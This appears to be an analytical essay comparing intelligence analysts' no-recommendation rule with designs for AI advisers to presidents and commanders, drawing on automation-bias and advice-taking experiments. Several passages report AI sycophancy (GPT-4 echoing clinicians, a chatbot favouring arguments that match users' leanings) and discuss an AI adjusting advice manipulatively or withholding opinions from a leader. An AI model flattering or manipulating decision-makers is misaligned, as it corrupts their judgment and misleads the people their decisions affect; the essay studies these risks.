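Agency directors find it hard to stay out of policy, because they lead the analysts but also serve the president. The National Security Archive says Robert Gates managed analysis in the 1980s knowing that the CIA's director, William Casey, wanted certain kinds of conclusions. In the Los Angeles Times' *Has Gates learned his lesson?*, a former analyst says that politicisation began in 1982, when Casey requested an estimate of Soviet support for terrorism. That is one participant's accusation, but it shows how a director can press a view without asking anyone to recommend a policy.

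The best-known failure under the rule against recommending policy is the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, in which the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles. Analysts can become attached to a wrong answer even when they have no policy to defend. RAND quotes a presidential commission's finding that the analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions" about Saddam Hussein's intentions.

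Whether political pressure also contributed is disputed. The presidential commission found that no analysts had changed their judgments because of political pressure, and a 2004 Senate report found no specific cases of analysts being pressured over Iraq's weapons. Tomes reports that Senate Democrats thought this finding overlooked the administration's skewing of the intelligence. A later Senate report led the committee's chairman to accuse the administration of repeatedly presenting unsubstantiated intelligence as fact.

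Officials can also put pressure on analysts through the way they word a question. Before the war, officials kept asking where Iraq's weapons were. Pherson and Pherson note that many intelligence professionals would have preferred the question "What is the status of Iraq's programmes?", which doesn't assume that the weapons exist. An analyst who answers the first question can easily adopt its assumption, even without recommending a policy.

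Leaders can also ignore the analysis. Paul Pillar, then the senior analyst for the Middle East, says the administration went to war without asking for any high-level assessment of Iraq. He thinks that if the intelligence as a whole implied any policy, it was to avoid war or prepare for a messy aftermath. The rule against recommending policy doesn't help when leaders have already decided and want only supporting facts.

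Avoiding recommendations doesn't keep analysts out of political fights, because a policy can depend on a fact. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026), who was working at the White House in January 2025, says it asked the National Intelligence Council that month whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang to invade the United States. A "yes" from the council, a senior group of analysts, would have supported the use of a wartime law against foreign nationals. The council answered only the factual question, concluding that the gang had not acted on the government's orders. Curlee says that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, removed the council's acting chair as a result. The administration says it was restoring objectivity.

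Curlee points out that Directive 203 binds analysts but not the leaders who bury their work. The agencies do have ombudsmen to investigate complaints of bias or political interference. Zulauf (2021), in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, describes doing this job in 2020, when analysts complained about the handling of intelligence on election interference. The inquiry found attempts at politicisation that led to the top of ODNI. Zulauf went to tell the director, John Ratcliffe, carrying a signed resignation letter, but Ratcliffe let the report go out unchanged.

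### Has anyone measured whether the rule improves decisions?

Agencies collect evidence about analysis, not decisions. Zulauf says that surveys and evaluations generally show that politicisation is rare, although analysts may not report pressure from people who control their careers. Officials also rate papers against the standards in Directive 203. In *The ODNI Rating Scale*, van Gelder (2019) questions how well this method works. Even a perfect rating would show only that a paper met the standards, not that it helped a leader make a better decision.

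The reports that Davis reviews drew on experienced officials, who mostly complained that analysis was not useful enough. The reports don't compare similar decisions made with and without an analyst's recommendation. Comparing the American system with the British and Canadian ones can't isolate the effect of recommendations on its own, because the systems also differ in size and in many other ways. Researchers could test the effect in a war game by giving every team the same assessment and adding a recommendation for a randomly chosen half. Without such evidence, support for the rule rests on argument and professional experience.

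### How well the rule fits an AI adviser

Intelligence analysts answer factual questions but do not recommend actions. An AI that followed their rule would tell a president that a ceasefire had a 30% chance of lasting and explain why, but it would not say whether to sign. Miller's evaluative AI normally withholds its answer to the factual question too, so the analysts' rule gives it little support. An analyst who set out the evidence for and against the ceasefire lasting, without judging how likely it was to last, would not be following the directive.

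The worry that analysts will defend a policy they recommended applies only partly to AI. An AI that has recommended sanctions might describe their results too favorably, much as the language models tested by Giannouris and colleagues slanted their wording when they had an aim. But a designer can have one copy of the AI assess the sanctions without seeing what another copy recommended, while a human analyst can't easily forget their own earlier advice.

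Kent's worry about pleasing the boss applies more directly. An AI has no career, so the assignments, travel and performance reviews that Zulauf lists among the ways agencies can pressure analysts would not matter to it. But it can be sycophantic, as GPT-4 seemed to be when it echoed clinicians' diagnoses, and forbidding it to recommend treatments would not have prevented this. An AI's owner can also change its instructions or replace it, and the AI can't resign in protest as Zulauf was prepared to do. People outside the owner's control would have to do for an AI what ombudsmen are meant to do for analysts.

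An AI that serves several departments or successive governments has a good reason to avoid recommendations, because it needs the trust of all of them. An official could easily adapt the Phersons' test by asking the AI the same question on behalf of a rival department and checking whether its assessment changes. But if each official uses a private AI adviser, they may have no shared assessment to trust.

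The accountability argument applies at least as strongly to AI, since voters can't remove it either. As with analysts, this is a reason for the leader to make the decision, but not necessarily a reason to hide the AI's opinion. The argument that the leader knows more depends on what the leader tells the AI. Davis notes that analysts are often not fully informed about their own government's intentions. A president could explain those intentions to an AI, including how much risk of war would be acceptable, and the AI could work out which option best served them. But the president might not know in advance how much risk would be acceptable, or might be unwilling to write it down.

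The biggest difference may be who else gives advice. Analysts can leave out recommendations because leaders get plenty of them from other people. Pherson and Pherson observe that almost everyone a leader meets is an advocate, which makes a neutral analyst valuable. Gates likewise told analysts in 1992 that a policymaker who wanted one person's opinion could ask any of a dozen outside experts. A president with a full staff could use an AI the same way, for assessments that the staff have to take into account in their competing proposals. A mayor with two assistants may have nobody else who can compare the options, and would lose more if the AI declined to say which one it would choose.

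## What the findings suggest for AI advisers to leaders

An AI could obey a president's every order and still, in effect, make the president's decisions, if the president adopted whatever it recommended and couldn't tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. The Guardian's *OpenAI CEO tells Federal Reserve confab that entire job categories will disappear* (2025) reported that in July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a future in which presidents follow ChatGPT's recommendations. Altman worried that a president might be unable to improve on the AI's advice or even understand it. A general or a chief executive could be in the same position. Whoever trained the AI, or could change its instructions, would then have a large influence on the country, army or company without holding any office in it.

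### How leaders use AI so far

Most of the public evidence of how leaders use AI comes from the leaders themselves, who choose what to reveal. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) reports that President Trump said "I use AI. Yes, I do" in September 2026 but wouldn't say how. Senator Tommy Tuberville has said that on long drives he asks ChatGPT about subjects such as Medicare. Il Blog di Beppe Grillo (2025), an Italian site, reports in *Quando il politico consulta ChatGPT, il caso del primo ministro svedese* that Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in 2025 that he used AI tools.

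In October 2026, critics in South Korea objected that the heads of two new agencies, which investigate and prosecute crimes, were attending Cabinet meetings. They feared for the agencies' independence. President Lee Jae Myung asked Google's Gemini whether the agency heads could attend and posted its reply, which called the argument against their attendance sophistry. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that opposition politicians then posted Gemini answers that they said supported their concerns. *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that when the newspaper Chosun Ilbo asked Gemini whether the arrangement was right, Gemini replied that, in principle, the agency heads weren't among the people who attend.

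Lee said Gemini had helped to check legal facts, not to decide how to govern. The timing supports this, because Lee had been telling the heads of government agencies to attend since late 2025. Lee seems to have used AI to defend a decision already made, which is almost the opposite of what Altman described. But a leader who did follow an AI blindly would have little reason to publicise it.

Armed forces use AI more systematically. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that during the war against Iran, US Central Command relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to identify targets. According to these reports, information that had taken hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes. The reports don't show how often commanders questioned the system's output.

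### Experiments on military judgment

The experiments closest to leaders' use of AI advisers tested members of the public and trainee officers. In the largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then saw a randomly right or wrong recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

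Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with a middling amount of knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer 25% of the time after seeing its recommendation, compared with 20% for people with the least and 16% for those with the most. They interpret the peak as overreliance among people who know just enough to feel confident. However, these figures include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they don't show who relied on the AI too much. The results for people who had done badly during practice are better evidence. The share of them who used the AI's advice correctly rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

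Kahn and her co-authors repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer by eye, the comparison group switched to the AI's wrong answer about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

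The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Military training may explain these differences, but the cadets also volunteered, came from one country and answered three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar.

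The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates underreliance, because the researchers seem to have counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which people were right from the start and had no reason to switch. The number of rounds the figure covers is about what that method would produce.

Armed forces have made both kinds of error, with deadly results. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people and were partly the fault of the Patriot missile system's automated identification of aircraft. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

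Horowitz and Kahn chose members of the public partly because fairly junior personnel, not White House officials, would do this task. Their results are therefore better evidence about radar operators than about presidents.

### What power does to advice-taking

Research on power suggests that leaders may take too little advice. The first study in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) looked at 208 people who were about to start business school. Those who reported having more power at work also reported more confidence in their own judgment, and their colleagues rated them as slightly less open to advice. The colleagues tended to see people who took advice as better leaders.

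Two experiments then changed participants' sense of power. In one, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power, some about a time when they lacked it, and the rest about their recent meals. In the other, 126 students wrote about having or lacking power and estimated the tuition fees of seven US universities. In both, participants saw someone else's estimates and could revise their own.

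| | After writing about having power | After writing about lacking power |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, coins | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Weight of advice, tuition fees | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Confidence in first estimates, coins | 4.32 | 3.90 |
| Confidence in first estimates, tuition fees | 3.78 | 3.18 |

People who wrote about their meals gave the advice a weight of 0.26, so feeling powerful seems to have made more difference than feeling powerless. The powerful group had no good reason for their extra confidence, because their first estimates were no more accurate than the other group's.

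In the coin experiment, the advice was always correct to the nearest dollar, so ignoring it was bound to make answers less accurate. In the tuition experiment, the advice came from real students' estimates, which varied in quality. The powerful group's final answers were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. The difference in how much weight the groups gave the advice probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because even with perfect advice, a weight of 0.19 instead of 0.25 would have increased the error by only about 8%, or roughly $700.

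Writing for a few minutes about having power only weakly resembles governing a country. The advice also came from another person, not an AI, and participants had committed to an answer before seeing it. Experienced ministers may have learned to use advisers well, or may have spent years among people who never disagree with them.

The findings on overreliance and on power can both apply to the same leader, who might dismiss AI advice that contradicts their view and quote advice that supports it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that decision-makers may follow only the advice they find intuitively appealing, even when the AI is far more capable than they are.

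### From the laboratory to the office

Leaders make few decisions of any one kind, so they have little chance to learn how good an adviser is. Suppose a president faces four border crises in a term, and each later turns out to have had a right answer. An AI that is right 90% of the time would have about a 66% chance of getting all four right, and one that is right only 70% of the time would still have about a 24% chance. The students who learned to distrust an AI within four conversations had an easier task, because the worst AI was wrong every time and they saw the correct answer immediately.

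A president may never learn which choice was correct. If the president holds back after a shooting and no war follows, nobody can find out whether a strike would have ended the dispute sooner. Even physicians who saw the result of each of their 60 treatment decisions continued to trust meaningless labels.

Researchers can count how often people over-rely on AI when identifying aircraft, because each aircraft is either friendly or hostile. A decision about how much risk of war to accept to deter future attacks has no agreed right answer to check against, because people disagree about the aim. The findings therefore apply better to the factual questions behind a decision, such as who ordered an attack, than to the decision itself.

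Most participants also worked alone, whereas leaders have staff who can catch an AI's mistakes. But the staff may be using AI too. *No 10 says PM writes 'most of his own speeches'* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a photographer caught an aide to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, asking ChatGPT how to make a speech "a little more emotive". Editing a speech this way is harmless enough, but relying on the same AI for advice could make several advisers less useful than they appear. If three advisers each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and reach their views separately, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all three copy one AI that is also right 80% of the time, the leader will see three people agree, but they will be right only 80% of the time.

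Under time pressure, leaders could move further towards an AI's recommendation, as the pathologists did, or become worse at correcting its mistakes, as people solving puzzles did. In a military crisis, the speed itself can be dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists the pace of AI-enabled warfare and the loss of human checks on escalation among the risks that researchers associate with military AI. Many other decisions, such as those on a budget or a treaty, take months, which leaves time for several people to examine a recommendation.

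Some differences suggest that leaders would do better than the people in these experiments. A decision about war matters far more than a ten-cent bonus, and even small bonuses made people reject more wrong answers. Leaders also know things about their rivals, allies and voters that an AI may not.

### One border incident, four designs

Suppose soldiers from a neighbouring country kill three border guards overnight. The president must decide by morning whether to order an air strike on the soldiers' base or demand a joint inquiry. The president thinks there is an 80% chance that the neighbour's government ordered the attack, and would strike only if that chance were at least 70%. An AI with access to the intelligence puts the chance at 40% and would recommend an inquiry. Nobody yet knows which estimate is better.

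**Immediate recommendation.** The president opens the briefing and reads "Demand an inquiry", followed by the 40% estimate and the reasons for it. The best support for this design is the finding that people usually decide better with an AI's help than alone, especially when the AI is better at the task. The recommendation also reaches the president before a public commitment to strike makes it hard to back down. In the trial of clinicians using GPT-4, those who saw the AI's analysis first made better final decisions than those who gave their own answer first.

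The AI could be wrong and the president could follow it anyway. The people who adopted invented answers about films became much more confident as they became less accurate. An AI that wrongly blamed the neighbour's government might persuade a cautious president to go to war in the same way. The recommendation also includes the AI's judgment of how bad a war would be, which the president may not notice. And if the neighbour has the same AI, its officials could ask the AI what it would recommend in the president's position and plan accordingly.

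**Evidence only.** The AI reports that intercepted messages contain no order to attack and that the soldiers' unit has a record of smuggling, but also that the neighbour moved artillery towards the border two days earlier. It doesn't say what to do. Intelligence analysts do something similar, although they would also estimate the chance that the government ordered the attack. Seeing quotations without the AI's judgment seemed to help fact-checkers on claims that were hard for the AI. This offers some support for giving leaders only evidence, since a rare crisis is likely to be hard for the AI too.

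A confident president could seize on the artillery and ignore the rest. The AI, or the official who wrote its instructions, could also steer the decision by not mentioning the artillery. Both problems are harder to spot because the AI never states a preference.

If this AI won't answer when the president asks "What would you do?", another one will. Pasting secret intelligence into a commercial chatbot would be a serious security risk, but a president could describe the situation in general terms and get an answer from an AI that knows much less. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* studies a similar problem with people playing city managers, who could consult a personal AI as well as their organisation's. One policy it tests has the organisation's AI adjust its advice to counteract the personal AI's. In a presidential office, that would come uncomfortably close to manipulation.

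**The leader writes down a view first.** The president writes "80%, strike" with a few sentences of reasons, then sees the AI's recommendation. The trainee teachers who answered first were better at resisting misleading advice. A written view also gives the staff an independent judgment to compare with the AI's.

But this design is hardest for leaders who dislike changing their minds. People who had written about having power gave advice a weight of 0.19. If the president did the same, the estimate would fall from 80% to about 72%, and the president would still order the strike. People who had written about lacking power gave advice a weight of 0.28, which would lower the estimate to about 69%, just below the president's threshold. Those weights come from guesses about coins, so they only illustrate how a small difference in openness to advice could change a major decision. The veterinary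 radiologists moved even less, changing fewer than 1% of their answers after seeing the AI's.

The AI may also skew its analysis towards the president's view. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people stated their leaning on tasks such as investing money or judging a public policy, then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning than if it opposed it. To avoid this, the AI should finish its analysis before it receives the president's note.

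A president in a hurry can get past this step by typing one word or asking an aide to write the note. The aide might then ask an AI to draft it, and the supposedly independent judgment would come from the AI.

The AI could also advise selectively. It could make a recommendation only when it was confident, in which case it would probably make none here. Or, like the alert in German breast screening, it could object only when the president seemed about to make a serious mistake. Radiologists accepted more than a thousand of those late alerts, which suggests that experts will sometimes reopen a decision in response to one specific objection.

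Selective advice may also work well for confident people. In the experiment on financial decisions, people who thought highly of their own skill accepted more advice after the AI had stayed silent a few times. Wolczynski and colleagues never told participants whether they or the AI had been right, so the result doesn't depend on quick feedback, which leaders lack. But making a president more willing to accept an AI's rare warnings helps only if the warnings are usually right.

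A rule for when an AI should speak is harder to set for wars than for mammograms, because there are too few border crises to check whether an AI that is 90% confident is right nine times out of ten. The AI's silence could also mislead, because a general who wants a strike could tell the president that the AI had raised no objection. The president can ask for the AI's view, and if it always answers, it withholds advice only until asked. The president might then ask more and more often, as the chess-club players did when they could request the best move.

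### Should a leader get the answer on request?

Supporters of withholding AI recommendations can accept that it will make some decisions worse. They want leaders to remain able to question the AI, which may take practice, since people can lose skills they stop using. A president whose only reason for a strike is that the AI recommended it also can't answer properly to voters, a court or the families of the dead.

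Opponents reply that a president's poor judgment doesn't improve when an AI withholds advice. The president can still order the strike, and the people living near the border will suffer if it is a mistake. If power already makes people discount advice, hiding good advice could make the problem worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* goes further and recommends that governments prepare now, for example by easing procurement rules and building AI systems secure enough for sensitive work, so that officials can get AI's help at important moments.

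That argument assumes that the leader's aims are reasonably good. Better advice would also help a ruler who wanted to crush an opposition party or seize a neighbour's territory. Withholding only the AI's recommendation would offer little protection, because such a ruler could use accurate evidence almost as well. Having the AI refuse to help with the plan at all would be a stronger safeguard.

An AI that refuses a legitimate leader's direct request for its opinion also takes a decision away from the leader, because in practice its developer would be choosing how the leader is advised. A rule about when the AI gives its opinion is easier to defend if the leader adopts it before a crisis or a legislature makes it law. For example, a law could require presidents to record their reasons before seeing an AI's recommendation on the use of force, and to show both to the Cabinet. A president could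 still consult another chatbot in private, but the Cabinet would have two separate views to compare and a chance to object.

In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson (2026) also looks to other people for protection. Asked how anyone could tell whether a president was in control or merely endorsing a machine's conclusion, Bryson answered that there is no simple way to monitor this, and that more powerful people have a greater need for a network around them that holds them to account. For difficult questions, Bryson tries several independent AI models, preferably from different countries. If one model put the chance that the neighbour's government ordered the attack at 40% and a second put it at 75%, the president would learn that the first estimate was less certain than it looked. A second estimate of 40% would be reassuring only to the extent that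 the two models were trained on different data.
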